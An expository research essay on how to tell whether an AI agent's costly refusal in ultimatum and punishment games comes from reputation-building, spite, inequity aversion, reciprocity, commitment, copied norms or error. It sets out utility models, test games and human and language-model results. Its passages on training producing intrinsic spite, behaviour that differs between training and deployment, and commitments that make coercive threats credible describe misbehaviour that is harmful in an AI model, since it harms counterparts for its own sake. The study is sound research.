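# Distinguishing reputation-building from spite, inequity aversion and commitment in AI agent behavior

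## One costly act, several possible motives

In the ultimatum game, a two-player bargaining game from experimental economics, a proposer suggests how to split a fixed sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. The players receive the proposed split if the responder accepts and nothing if it refuses. Suppose the sum is $10, the proposer offers $2, and the responder, an AI agent, refuses. The agent has given up $2 and the proposer has lost $8.

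*Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) sets out the standard economic prediction that, if both players maximize their own money and both know it, the responder accepts any positive offer and the proposer makes the smallest one possible. The paper also lists explanations that economists have proposed for why responders nonetheless refuse, including spite, reciprocity, inequity aversion, anger and frustration. An AI agent's refusal is similarly hard to explain. The agent may be building a reputation, harming a rival as an end in itself, objecting to an unequal outcome, or keeping to a policy it fixed earlier, and the refusal looks identical in every case. To tell these motives apart, a researcher has to change something and see whether the refusal goes away.

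The refusal in the $10 game is both costly punishment and holdout. Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another's. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of models that act on people's behalf, counts an ultimatum refusal as punishment of this kind. Holdout means refusing or delaying an agreement that would leave one better off than no agreement. Each can also occur without the other. An agent that pays $1 to have a cheating partner fined $3 is punishing with no deal on the table, and a seller who turns down a decent bid in the hope of a better one is holding out, whether or not the buyer loses anything by it.

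It also matters whether the game is one-shot or repeated. In one-shot play, the two sides meet once and nobody later acts on what happened. In repeated play, they meet again, or the responder later meets others who may have heard about it.

### Two kinds of agent

A reinforcement-learning agent receives a number, called a reward, after it acts, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. If the reward is only the dollars won, and every game is against a stranger who knows nothing of earlier games, the agent should learn to take the $2, because refusing earns it nothing now or in later games. If such an agent keeps refusing, either its reward includes something besides dollars or it has not finished learning.

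A language-model agent is built on a network trained to predict large amounts of human writing, and it receives its situation as text. The responder's prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) is typical. According to the prompt, the model is taking part in an experiment called the Ultimatum Game, a proposer with 100 tokens of real monetary value has offered it some number of them, and rejection leaves both sides with 0. The model must then choose "Accept" or "Reject". The prompt leaves open whether another round will follow.

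The two kinds overlap, since developers now train language models with reinforcement learning too. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play (a model playing against itself) on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Routes to the same refusal

The first possible motive is reputation-building, in which the agent accepts a loss now so that those who learn of the act treat it better later. If the next proposer hears that this responder turned down $2 and offers $5 instead, the responder gains $3, which is $1 more than it gave up by refusing. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes how responders who always reject unfair offers gain a reputation as tough bargainers. This motive requires future interactions. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* points out that such strategic reasoning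 does not apply if the responder is unlikely to meet the same proposer again. It would still apply, however, if other future proposers learned of the refusal.

Spite can motivate a responder to refuse an offer even when it expects no future interactions. A spiteful responder places negative value on the proposer's payoff, regardless of who is ahead or what the proposer has done. Refusing costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so a responder that values each dollar of the proposer's loss at 30 cents gets $2.40 worth of satisfaction, more than the $2 it gives up.

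An inequity-averse responder dislikes the gap between the two payoffs, usually more when it is behind than when it is ahead. Accepting would leave it $6 behind. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, but their payoffs are equal.

The agent may also refuse because of a commitment. Before play began, the agent or its developer may have fixed a rule to refuse anything under $4. A proposer who knew of the rule would have reason to offer $4, but this one offered $2. Refusing now brings no gain, and the agent refuses because it is following the rule. The rule was meant to secure a better offer in this game, whereas a reputation-builder refuses for the sake of gains still to come.

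Another possible motive is negative reciprocity, the desire to harm someone because of how they acted, not because of the resulting payoffs. A responder with this motive wants to harm the proposer for choosing to offer $2 when they could have offered $5. If a coin toss had produced the same $2, the responder would not want to harm anyone.

The literature does not use these words consistently. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences under at least some conditions, so by their definition a vengeful agent is spiteful. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat spite and aversion to being behind as equivalent in their model, so their conclusion that spite drives refusals does not rule out what other economists would call inequity aversion.

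Two more mundane explanations remain. A language model may refuse $2 because its training text contains many examples of people doing so. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which put ultimatum offers to language models after inducing emotions in them, notes that the game is widely studied and that the effects of emotion on play are well represented in training data. Naming the game at the start of the prompt makes recall even easier. The agent may also have been mistaken about who gets what. One model in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) apparently misread the size of the payoffs and maximized penalties it should have minimized.

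The ultimatum game does a poor job of separating these motives, because a low offer is unkind and also leaves the responder behind. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, raise the same objection to most punishment experiments. People who meet a cheat in these games both lose money and fall behind the cheat. Since the fine is typically three times the fee the punisher pays, punishing both hurts the cheat and narrows the gap. (In the $10 game the ratio is four to one.) Claessens and colleagues therefore separate strategies that respond to the other player's actions, such as negative reciprocity, from those that respond to relative payoffs, such as spite and inequity aversion. They leave out reputation because their games were anonymous.

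### What a motive is, for a machine

An agent's motive can be defined as the consideration its choice depends on, meaning that the choice would change if that consideration were removed and everything else stayed the same. Saying that an agent "dislikes" a rival or "wants" to harm it is then shorthand for a pattern of dependence, and the tests don't have to settle whether a program really wants or feels anything.

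*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of intention that is close to this idea and covers both reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its act if another act would be just as good for the agent once that other act was also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In the paper's example, a woman waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

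The same method works for the $2 offer. If the responder is guaranteed that accepting will get it the same treatment from later proposers as refusing would, a pure reputation-builder will take the money. A spiteful responder will still refuse, because accepting would leave the proposer with $8.

This definition also distinguishes foreseen harm from intended harm. Ward and colleagues imagine a man who burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy someone else's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The proposer's loss of $8 may be similar, since a reputation-builder can foresee that loss without refusing the offer in order to cause it.

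Two complications matter for experiments. First, an agent's intention depends on how it represents its situation. If an experimenter plans a single round but doesn't tell the agent, a language model that expects more rounds can still refuse an offer to build a reputation. Second, an agent can act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, but who would keep the money if only one of these were on offer. A responder could likewise refuse out of both spite and concern for reputation, with neither motive sufficient alone, in which case removing either one would make it accept. But if either motive were sufficient alone, the responder would still refuse after one was removed, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the removed motive played no part. To avoid this mistake, the experiment also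 needs to test what happens when both are removed.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" in a similarly modest sense. It treats ascribing motivations to an AI as a way to model its inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions, without claiming that some part of the network is shaped like a motivation. In this sense, a motivation can be as simple as "a closing bracket should follow an opening bracket."

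### Why a trait arose and what it now aims at

Biologists have long distinguished what a choice depends on today from how the agent came to choose that way. In *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, Vromen (2017) applies this distinction, which he takes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, to costly punishment. An ultimate explanation accounts for why a trait evolved, while a proximate explanation accounts for what produces the behavior when it happens.

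*High-testosterone men reject low ultimatum game offers* discusses the idea that people refuse low offers out of a taste for fairness, and where that taste might come from. One suggestion is that people act as if accepting a low offer might damage their reputation and hurt them later. If so, fairness is the motive, and concern for reputation explains why people have it. In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) consider a related explanation for why people punish when nobody is watching and they will never meet the target again, which is that the laboratory may not match the conditions in which human psychology evolved.

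Training can do the same to a machine. If a responder learns over thousands of repeated games in which refusing $2 leads to better offers, training strengthens whatever computation produces the refusals. That computation might be a forecast of later offers, a plain aversion to getting less than the proposer, or a negative weight on the proposer's money. All three lead the agent to refuse during training and earn the same reward, so the reward gives no grounds for preferring one to another. In a game that the agent knows to be one-shot, the forecaster accepts the $2 and the other two refuse. Training selected all three because a reputation for refusing brought better offers, but only the forecaster is itself motivated by reputation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that very similar behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes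 in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training might produce spite. A spiteful disposition can benefit an agent because others give way when they believe it will accept large losses in a conflict. Such spite can still be intrinsic, because training favors the disposition for its effect on others, while the agent harms them as an end in itself. Spite can also help an agent directly if developers select whichever agent scores highest relative to the rest, since lowering a rival's score is then as good as raising its own. An agent that learns by imitation may pick up spite from people who retaliate even when it does them no good. Or a useful habit of deterrence may generalize badly. In their toy example, all the agents in training cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. Nobody defects, so the punishment never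 happens and training doesn't correct its excessive harshness.

### What hangs on the answer

If reputation drives a conflict, the remedy is to change the agent's surroundings. The agent has less to gain by refusing if future partners can't see its past acts or if the relationship is shorter. A spiteful agent would still refuse, even with strangers and in secret. Spite also makes conflict more likely, as Macé and colleagues explain, because an agent that values its counterpart's losses is hurt less by a mutually destructive conflict and gains more from victory.

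Dealing with spite means changing the agent. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting models on absolute instead of relative performance, replacing zero-sum games in training with tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering the data that models imitate. *SPIRAL* shows that training language models on zero-sum games is already a working method, but it doesn't show that this makes them spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research organization behind the essay on spite, reported in its review of 2025 that it had been studying whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, where the total payoff is fixed, generalizes to spitefulness. It had not yet published that work.

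Changing an agent's preferences so that it no longer accepts losses to hurt others may make it easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues accept that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they perceive as less spiteful, but expect the effect to be fairly small, because competitors may not know what shaped the agent's preferences or may already have committed to a course of action. That seems plausible for a secretive developer, but less so for one that advertises how gentle its agents are. Macé and colleagues still want AIs to punish uncooperative behavior sometimes, provided the aim is to deter it. Commitment might provide that deterrence without spite, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that the ability to bind oneself can make coercive threats credible as well as hold agents to cooperation.

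So the motive has to be identified before anyone tries to correct the behavior, and no single change to the game is enough to identify it. A responder that still refuses in secret and in a final round is not necessarily spiteful, since refusals driven by inequity aversion, negative reciprocity or commitment would also persist. Letting the proposer keep its $8 even after a refusal should stop a spiteful responder from refusing, but it should also stop an inequity-averse one, which would now fall $8 behind by refusing, and one seeking payback, which could no longer hurt the proposer. The case for spite is therefore built by elimination, by showing that the responder keeps refusing after changes that should have stopped it under each of the other motives.

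| If the refusal comes from | this change should stop it |
|---|---|
| Reputation-building | Make this the agent's last encounter, hide the refusal from everyone it will deal with later, or prevent them from recognizing it |
| Spite | Let the proposer keep the $8 whatever the responder does |
| Inequity aversion | Pay the responder an extra $6 whatever it decides, without the proposer's knowledge, so that accepting leaves both with $8 |
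| Negative reciprocity | Let a random draw set the $2 offer in place of the proposer |
| Commitment | Release the agent from its earlier policy before it answers |
| A copied norm | Keep the payoffs but describe a situation that does not resemble the ultimatum game |
| Error | Restate the payoffs plainly and check that the agent can work out who gets what |

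## Spite, inequity aversion and reciprocity: tests that change the payoffs

Spite and inequity aversion are both preferences about who ends up with how much money. A researcher can therefore write each as a formula, work out when an agent with that preference would refuse the $2, and look for a game in which the two formulas predict different choices. Negative reciprocity also depends on how the offer came about, so isolating it requires changing that rather than the payoffs.

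### Two formulas for the same refusal

The usual formula for inequity aversion comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. If x is the agent's own payoff and y is the other player's, the agent's utility is

- x − α(y − x) when the agent is behind, and
- x − β(x − y) when the agent is ahead.

Alpha (α) is how much utility the agent loses for each dollar it is behind, and beta (β) is how much it loses for each dollar it is ahead. The usual assumptions are that β is not negative and that α is at least as large as β.

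A model of spite needs only one parameter, σ, with utility x − σy. This fits the verbal definition in Fehr and Schmidt (2006), *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*.

If a responder accepts an offer of $2 out of $10, it gets $2 and the proposer gets $8. This outcome is worth 2 − 6α to an inequity-averse responder and 2 − 8σ to a spiteful one. Refusing is worth 0 to both, so the inequity-averse responder refuses if α exceeds 1/3, and the spiteful responder refuses if σ exceeds 1/4. An observer can't tell from the refusal which inequality holds, or whether either does.

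Running the ordinary ultimatum game at every offer up to $5 may still not distinguish an inequity-averse responder from a spiteful one, because the two can have the same cutoff. The inequity-averse responder refuses every offer below 10α/(1 + 2α) dollars, and the spiteful one refuses every offer below 10σ/(1 + σ) dollars. For any σ below 1, these cutoffs are equal when α is σ/(1 − σ). For example, both are $2 when σ is 1/4 and α is 1/3.

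Rejecting a low offer doesn't distinguish spite from inequity aversion, because a responder with a low offer is always behind. When the agent is behind, the inequity-averse utility rearranges to (1 + α)x − αy, where x is the agent's payoff and y is the other player's. This is the spiteful utility on a different scale. The two preferences differ only when the agent is ahead, because an inequity-averse agent dislikes its lead and a spiteful one enjoys it. A spiteful agent in effect has a negative β, the parameter for how much an agent dislikes being ahead. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe note the special case where β equals −α, but they set β to zero for their main analysis, which makes the two motives equivalent in their results.

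### Games in which the formulas disagree

The obvious fix is to put the agent ahead. Suppose it has $12 and may pay $2 to destroy the $8 held by the other player, who has done nothing to it. A spiteful agent's utility is 12 − 8σ if it doesn't pay and 10 if it does, so it pays if σ exceeds 1/4. An inequity-averse agent never pays, because paying would widen its lead from $4 to $10 and lower its utility from 12 − 4β to 10 − 10β.

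Paying here costs the agent $2 and takes $8 from the other player, just as refusing does in the ultimatum game, so this test is more demanding than a general check for nastiness. If spite alone made the agent refuse the $2, it should pay here too, so keeping its money would mean that spite was not enough to explain the refusal.

Another game tests for inequity aversion when the agent is behind. Suppose the agent has $4, the other player has $10, and the agent can pay $1 to remove $1 from the other player. The gap stays at $6 if the agent pays, so an inequity-averse agent would lose a dollar without reducing the inequity. Paying is therefore evidence against inequity aversion as the whole explanation. The game is a poor test for spite, though, because a spiteful agent pays only if σ exceeds 1, meaning that it cares more about removing the other player's dollar than about keeping its own. An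 agent with a σ of 1/2 would refuse the $2 offer and destroy the innocent player's $8, but would keep its dollar in this game.

The same goes for an agent that wants to beat its rivals. If it values each dollar of lead at λ, its utility is x + λ(x − y), which is equivalent to spite with σ = λ/(1 + λ). However large λ gets, σ stays below 1, so the agent will never pay a dollar to take a dollar from a rival. Its lead would be unchanged and it would have a dollar less.

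In the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses loses only their own share, and the proposer keeps the $8 either way. Neither a spiteful responder nor an inequity-averse one refuses, at any value of α or σ. Some people in the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's impunity experiments did refuse, which is relevant to commitment. The game also helps test a language model for recall, since a model that refuses may be repeating what people do in the ultimatum game despite the changed rules.

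### Taking the choice away from the proposer

We can add negative reciprocity to the same framework crudely by assuming that the agent values each dollar the other player loses at rho (ρ) if that player chose to treat it badly, and at zero otherwise. Such a responder refuses a deliberate offer of $2 if ρ exceeds 1/4, the same threshold as for spite. When a lottery or a computer sets the offer, the ρ term becomes zero, but α and σ do not change.

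The proposer must still receive the $8. If an experimenter tells a language model only that "a computer" is making the offer, the model may reasonably conclude that nobody gets the other $8. It would then have no one to spite or to compare its payoff with, so the experimenter would learn very little from a drop in refusals.

Bone and Raihani, in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and...*, review experiments of this type and report that people punish unequal outcomes that arose at random or by accident, but are significantly more likely to punish when the other player created the inequality on purpose. If refusals fall by half when a lottery sets the offer instead of the proposer, the simplest interpretation is that half of the refusals depended on the proposer's choice.

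We should be cautious about that subtraction for two reasons. First, Fehr and Schmidt distinguish reciprocity toward hostile acts from reciprocity toward hostile people, and a lottery removes both, because the responder learns nothing about the proposer's character from a random offer. The experimenter could separate them by having the random $2 offer come from a proposer the responder knows has been stingy before. Second, people may object more to a gap that comes from luck. In *Luck or merit*, Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (2025) let participants vote for a costly central system that punished free riders. The poorer participants stood to gain from it and could use it to reduce inequality, but they did so only when luck had determined who started out rich. So a lottery might increase inequity aversion while removing the grounds for payback, and the comparison would then understate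 reciprocity.

The thresholds for all three motives, each acting alone, are as follows.

| Act | Inequity aversion | Spite | Negative reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse $2 of $10 when the proposer chose the offer | α above 1/3 | σ above 1/4 | ρ above 1/4 |
| Refuse $2 of $10 when a lottery chose the offer | α above 1/3 | σ above 1/4 | never |
| With $12, pay $2 to destroy an innocent player's $8 | never | σ above 1/4 | never |
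| When behind, pay $1 to remove $1 from a cheat | never | σ above 1 | ρ above 1 |
| Refuse $2 when the proposer keeps $8 regardless | never | never | never |

### Do people punish the gap or the offense?

Economists and psychologists have run versions of most of these tests on people, and they have disagreed for about twenty years over what the results mean.

The clearest evidence for inequity aversion comes from a game in which nobody has done anything wrong. In *Egalitarian motives in humans*, Dawes, Fowler and colleagues (2007) let participants pay to raise or lower each other's incomes when there was no cooperation to encourage. Participants did both, and inequality strongly influenced how often and by how much. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) used the game again in *The role of egalitarian motives in altruistic punishment*. A computer assigned random incomes to people in anonymous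 groups of four, and each person could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round so that reputation could play no part. 62 percent of participants cut another person's income at least once, and 31 percent did so five or more times out of a possible fifteen. The spending didn't decline over the five rounds, so early mistakes can't explain it.

Johnson and colleagues also separated general nastiness from egalitarianism. For each participant, they fitted a line showing how spending to reduce a target's income varied with that income relative to the rest of the group. A high line means the participant likes to reduce everyone's income, while a steep upward slope means they spend more on reducing the incomes of the rich than those of the poor. Most lines sloped upward, and 9 percent sloped down. People with steeper lines also did more to punish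 low contributors in a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that benefits the whole group.

The random income game shows that some people will pay to reduce an income gap. But as Bone and Raihani point out, no one in the game had cheated, so no one could take revenge. The result therefore doesn't establish that people ordinarily punish others to reduce a gap.

Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, tested whether people punish theft itself or the inequality it creates. They recruited 560 people online and paired them. One player started with $0.70, and the partner, who started with $0.10, $0.30 or $0.70, could take $0.20 of it. The first player could then pay $0.10 to fine the partner $0.30. The same $0.20 theft left the victim ahead ($0.50 to $0.30), level ($0.50 each) or behind ($0.50 to $0.90),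 depending on the version. A victim seeking payback should punish theft in all three versions. An inequity-averse victim should punish it only when behind, and then only if α, the weight given to being behind, exceeds 1/2. Theft increased punishment only in the version that left the victim behind. They concluded that people were sensitive to inequity and not to losses.

That was a strong conclusion for such a small experiment. The 280 potential punishers were spread over six conditions, about 47 in each, so a real but modest taste for revenge could easily have gone unnoticed. In a less discussed result, an average of 11.7 percent of players across the versions fined a partner who had taken nothing, and the punisher was never behind in those cases. Inequity aversion and payback both predict that no one would do this. Some of these players may have been spiteful, and some may have misread the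 instructions.

Bone and Raihani repeated the design with 4,912 people and added a fine that could not close the gap. For some players $0.05 removed $0.15 from the partner, and for others it removed only $0.05. The share of players who punished was:

| | Partner did not steal | Partner stole, victim not behind | Partner stole, victim behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 removes $0.15 | 4% | 19% | 34% |
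| $0.05 removes $0.05 | 3% | 6% | 10% |

Revenge is clear in the larger sample. In the top row, theft raised punishment from 4 to 19 percent even when it left the victim level or ahead. Being behind then raised it from 19 to 34 percent with the price of harm unchanged, which is about the most direct measure of inequity aversion in these experiments. The fines people chose are consistent with these results. Punishers who were behind most often picked the exact fine that made the payoffs equal, whereas those who weren't behind mostly picked the harshest one.

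The fall from 34 to 10 percent in the bottom row could reflect inequity aversion, the higher price of harm, or both, because the weaker fine can't reduce the gap and also makes harm three times as expensive. A victim with a ρ of 1/2 who didn't care about equality would pay for the strong fine but not the weak one. The row does show that some people pay to hurt a thief when equality can't be the reason. A player with a σ above 1/3 should use the strong fine on anybody, and the first column suggests that at most 4 percent of players are that spiteful.

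Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, had already tested equal-cost fines, with a more dramatic result. In their cooperation games, cooperators punished defectors, and many defectors punished cooperators. When punishment could no longer change the payoff difference between punisher and target, defectors stopped punishing, while cooperators spent more on it than before.

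The cooperators' behavior makes sense if they wanted each defector to lose a certain amount, since every dollar now bought less harm. Because the cooperators kept punishing, Falk and colleagues concluded that retaliation was the most important motive behind fairness-driven punishment. The defectors seem to have wanted to get further ahead, a form of spite that gives no reason to punish when a fine costs the punisher as much as the target. Inequity aversion explains their behavior poorly, because a defector normally earns more than the cooperators it fines. Bone and Raihani point out that in a group of three, an equal-cost fine can still make payoffs less spread out overall, so an egalitarian might pay for it. A two-player game rules this out, which is a good reason to use one when testing AI agents.

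More recent work has mostly favored payback as the motive for punishment. In *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, Marczyk (2017) argued that earlier experiments had confounded inequality with harm, and found that people did not reliably punish inequality unless someone had imposed a cost on another person. Even then, inequality was a secondary consideration. Raihani and McAuliffe, whose 2012 paper favored inequity aversion, have also changed their minds. They co-wrote *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion* (2021), which reports a pre-registered experiment with 2,426 Americans.

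*Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment* (Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026) tested whether reducing inequality before players can punish also reduces punishment, as it should if people punish free riders to restore equality. In the experiment, 320 participants in groups of four played a single round of a public goods game, then could spend 1 unit to remove 3 from another member. In half of the treatments, a tax redistributed the earnings before this punishment stage. Punishment did not differ significantly between treatments, and a survey measure of inequality aversion taken beforehand did not predict who would punish. The one exception, found in an exploratory analysis, was that redistribution reduced punishment of richer players when starting endowments were very unequal, ranging from 43 to 520 units. Perhaps inequity aversion becomes the main motive for punishment when gaps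 are extreme, but that would need a direct test.

The human experiments suggest that people punish mainly because of the offense, that being behind makes them readier to do so, and that unprovoked spite is uncommon at these prices. These findings conflict less than they seem to with the model of Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, in which a positive degree of spite is both necessary and sufficient for refusing any positive offer. Their result is a theorem about a utility function with three ingredients: the player's own money, a dislike of being behind (α), and a moral term, kappa (κ), which is the weight a player puts on what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The moral term can't produce refusals alone, since nobody would earn anything if everyone refused their own offers. The function omits reciprocity by design, because the paper compares the ultimatum game with the dictator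 game, where one player divides the money, the other has no say, and there is nothing to reciprocate. Only α could make anyone refuse in this model, so the theorem can't show whether real refusals come from α or from reciprocity.

Leaving the moral term out of the model can lead a researcher to overestimate α. The term reduces the weight on the player's own money to 1 − κ. If utility is linear in money and the responder would itself offer at least $2, it refuses $2 when α exceeds (1 − κ)/3. With a κ of 0.4, an α just above 0.2 is enough for refusal, but a researcher who left out κ would infer from the refusal that α is above 1/3.

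### What language models have shown so far

Many studies have had language models play these games, but few have varied the payoffs in ways that help identify motive. The ones described here used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or older commercial models.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, had language models act as judges. A first player divided $30 with a second. The judge could accept the division and collect $10, or pay a fee from it to eliminate the first player's share. The experimenters varied the division and the fee. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished unfair divisions, left fair ones alone, and took some account of the fee. DeepSeek-v3 punished unfair divisions at high rates and largely ignored the fee, while Qwen-2.5 seldom punished anyone.

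A response to unfairness doesn't quite prove a concern for fairness in this design. Punishment destroys everything the first player kept, so the same fee destroys more money when the division is more unequal. With a $2 fee, a purely spiteful judge with a σ of 0.1 would accept an even split, because destroying $15 is worth only $1.50 to it. It would punish a 27–3 split, because destroying $27 is worth $2.70, and so would appear to care about fairness. A fine of fixed size would remove this problem. DeepSeek-v3's indifference to the fee is similarly ambiguous, since a model following a rigid rule and a model with a very large σ or ρ would both pay every fee on offer. Raising the fee further would distinguish them.

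An appendix to Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tests for retaliation. Groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents played ten rounds of a public goods game in which an agent could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another member. Teo correlated the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it handed out in the next. Across six model sizes, the correlation was close to zero, ranging from −0.13 to +0.12, which Teo takes as a sign that the agents were not retaliating.

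The agents may not have been able to retaliate. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists what each member contributed to the pot that round but contains no record of earlier fines. It also tells the agent that sanctions are anonymous. An agent that can't see that it has been fined can't retaliate, even if it is inclined to. Teo adds that the software scored any reply it couldn't read as zero punishment, which would further obscure a real correlation. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence against negative reciprocity in these models.

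Whom the agents punished in the same experiment is more informative. At three of the six model sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), agents that contributed more received more punishment. Everyone gets the same return from the pot, so the highest contributor in a round earns the least before fines. Inequity aversion would direct punishment at the lowest contributors, who earn the most, and spite would give no reason to single out high contributors. The pattern reversed in the largest model and changed with the prompt's wording, so a response to surface features of the prompt is a better guess than any of these motives.

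### Why a fitted parameter is not yet a motive

A researcher can nearly always find the α and β that best fit a set of choices. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) did this for Google's Gemma-7B in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*. They ran ultimatum games with stakes from 2 to 10, and estimated α from the lowest offer the model usually accepted and β from its average offer. They obtained an α of about 0.454 and a β of about 0.542, and give typical human values as 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. They therefore describe the model as less inclined than people to punish unfair offers and more averse to having an unfair advantage.

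The estimated α is hard to reconcile with Gemma's behavior. The cutoff formula implies that a responder with an α of 0.454 should refuse anything below about $2.38 out of $10. But Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted essentially any positive offer, and a responder that accepts $1 out of $10 can't have an α above 1/8. The estimate seems to reflect the estimation procedure more than any dislike of being behind.

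The β may not measure only a dislike of being ahead, because a proposer might also offer nearly half if it expects the responder to refuse less. People have both motives. Fehr and Schmidt report that most human offers in the ultimatum game are between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, but that dictators, whose offers can't be refused, give away only 10 to 25 percent on average. A player with a β above 1/2 who is ahead would rather give a dollar away than keep it, up to the point where the shares are equal. A β of 0.542 therefore predicts that Gemma would split the money evenly as a dictator. If it gave less, its generous offers in the ultimatum game were at least partly strategic.

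Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a check that a fitted parameter should pass. Twelve open-weight models received a fixed schedule of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. Refusing an offer earned the responder nothing in the ordinary game and 40 points in the altered one. In the altered game, a responder that cares about points should refuse offers below about 40. Only R1-Distill put its cutoff there, and it was the only model trained to reason at length before answering. Two models moved their cutoffs part of the way, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B had no cutoff in the ordinary game. In the altered game it refused offers up to 30, close to the human cutoff, but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it fewer points than refusing would have.

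The altered game also separates spite from inequity aversion, because a refusal now leaves the responder ahead (assuming the proposer still gets nothing). An inequity-averse responder always accepts an even split, preferring 50 points each to a 40–0 lead. A spiteful responder compares 50 − 50σ with 40 and refuses the split if σ exceeds 1/5. R1-Distill accepted offers of 40 and above, which rules out all but negligible spite in its choices.

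Qwen3-8B's choices show that a good fit can be weak evidence of a motive. It accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Aversion to being ahead could explain this, but only with a β of at least 3/4. A proposer with such a β would split the sum evenly, yet Qwen3-8B offered about 22 percent as proposer. No single β describes both roles, so a stable dislike of being ahead did not produce the acceptances.

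Some of the models' choices in Bin Tareaf's experiments didn't depend on payoffs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to defect although both do better by cooperating, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Fitting α and β to each version separately would give different estimates of the same model's preferences, even though the payoffs were identical.

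A fitted α summarizes the choices it was estimated from. To interpret it as a motive of inequity aversion, a researcher has to show that the choices change when the gap changes and everything else stays the same. With the $10 game, the researcher could estimate α and σ from refusals, write down what each implies for the agent with $12 that can pay $2 to destroy another's $8, and only then run that second game. An agent with a σ of 0.3 should pay the $2, while an agent with an α of 3/7, which produces the same refusals, should keep it.

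## Reputation-building: the model and the test of the remaining horizon

A reputation-builder refuses $2 now to get higher offers later. The refusal is worthwhile if it can be expected to raise later proposers' offers by more than $2 in total.

Suppose that after a responder refuses $2, each later proposer offers $5 instead of $2 with probability 0.25. The refusal then brings the responder an extra 75 cents on average in each later encounter. With two encounters left after this one, the expected gain is $1.50, which is less than the $2 given up, but with three left it is $2.25, so refusing is worth it. In the last encounter, refusing brings no later gain, however sensitive proposers are to a refusal.

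Researchers can therefore test for reputation-building by making the same offer in the first and last encounters. A pure reputation-builder that refused the offer in the first should accept it in the last. Inequity aversion, spite and negative reciprocity alone shouldn't produce this change, because their weights (α, σ and ρ, respectively) don't depend on how many encounters remain.

The rule also covers games that end at random. If another encounter follows each one with probability δ, the responder can expect δ/(1 − δ) more of them, and refusing pays if δ exceeds 8/11, or about 0.73. With a 10 percent chance of ending after each encounter, the responder expects nine more and should refuse. At 25 percent it expects three more and should still refuse, though the gain is small. At 75 percent it expects a third of an encounter, worth 25 cents, and should take the $2. A game that ends at random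 has no known last round, and its expected future is as long in round 20 as in round 1. A researcher therefore has to compare games with different stopping probabilities, whereas a known ending allows a comparison between early and late rounds of the same game.

### Why proposers would believe the threat

The investment rule takes the proposers' reaction as given. In a game of known length, that reaction is hard to justify, as the economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 with his chain-store game. A chain store faces a series of potential competitors, one per period. Each decides whether to enter, and if it does, the store either fights, which costs both sides money, or acquiesces. The store does best when competitors stay out, but once one has entered, acquiescing is cheaper than fighting.

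In the last period the store has nobody left to deter, so it acquiesces. The last competitor foresees this and enters regardless of what happened before. A fight in the second-to-last period therefore can't keep anyone out, so the store acquiesces there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Every competitor enters and the store never fights. Dilmé and Kolb (2026) recount in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* that Selten himself found this implausible, because competitors who had watched the store fight several times would surely adjust.

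Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, offered the answer that economists still use. Competitors can't be certain what kind of store they face. If there is even a small chance that the store is tough, meaning that it always fights, then an ordinary store can profit by imitating a tough one until the end is near. (Theories of bargaining use the same device, a small chance that the other side is obstinate.)

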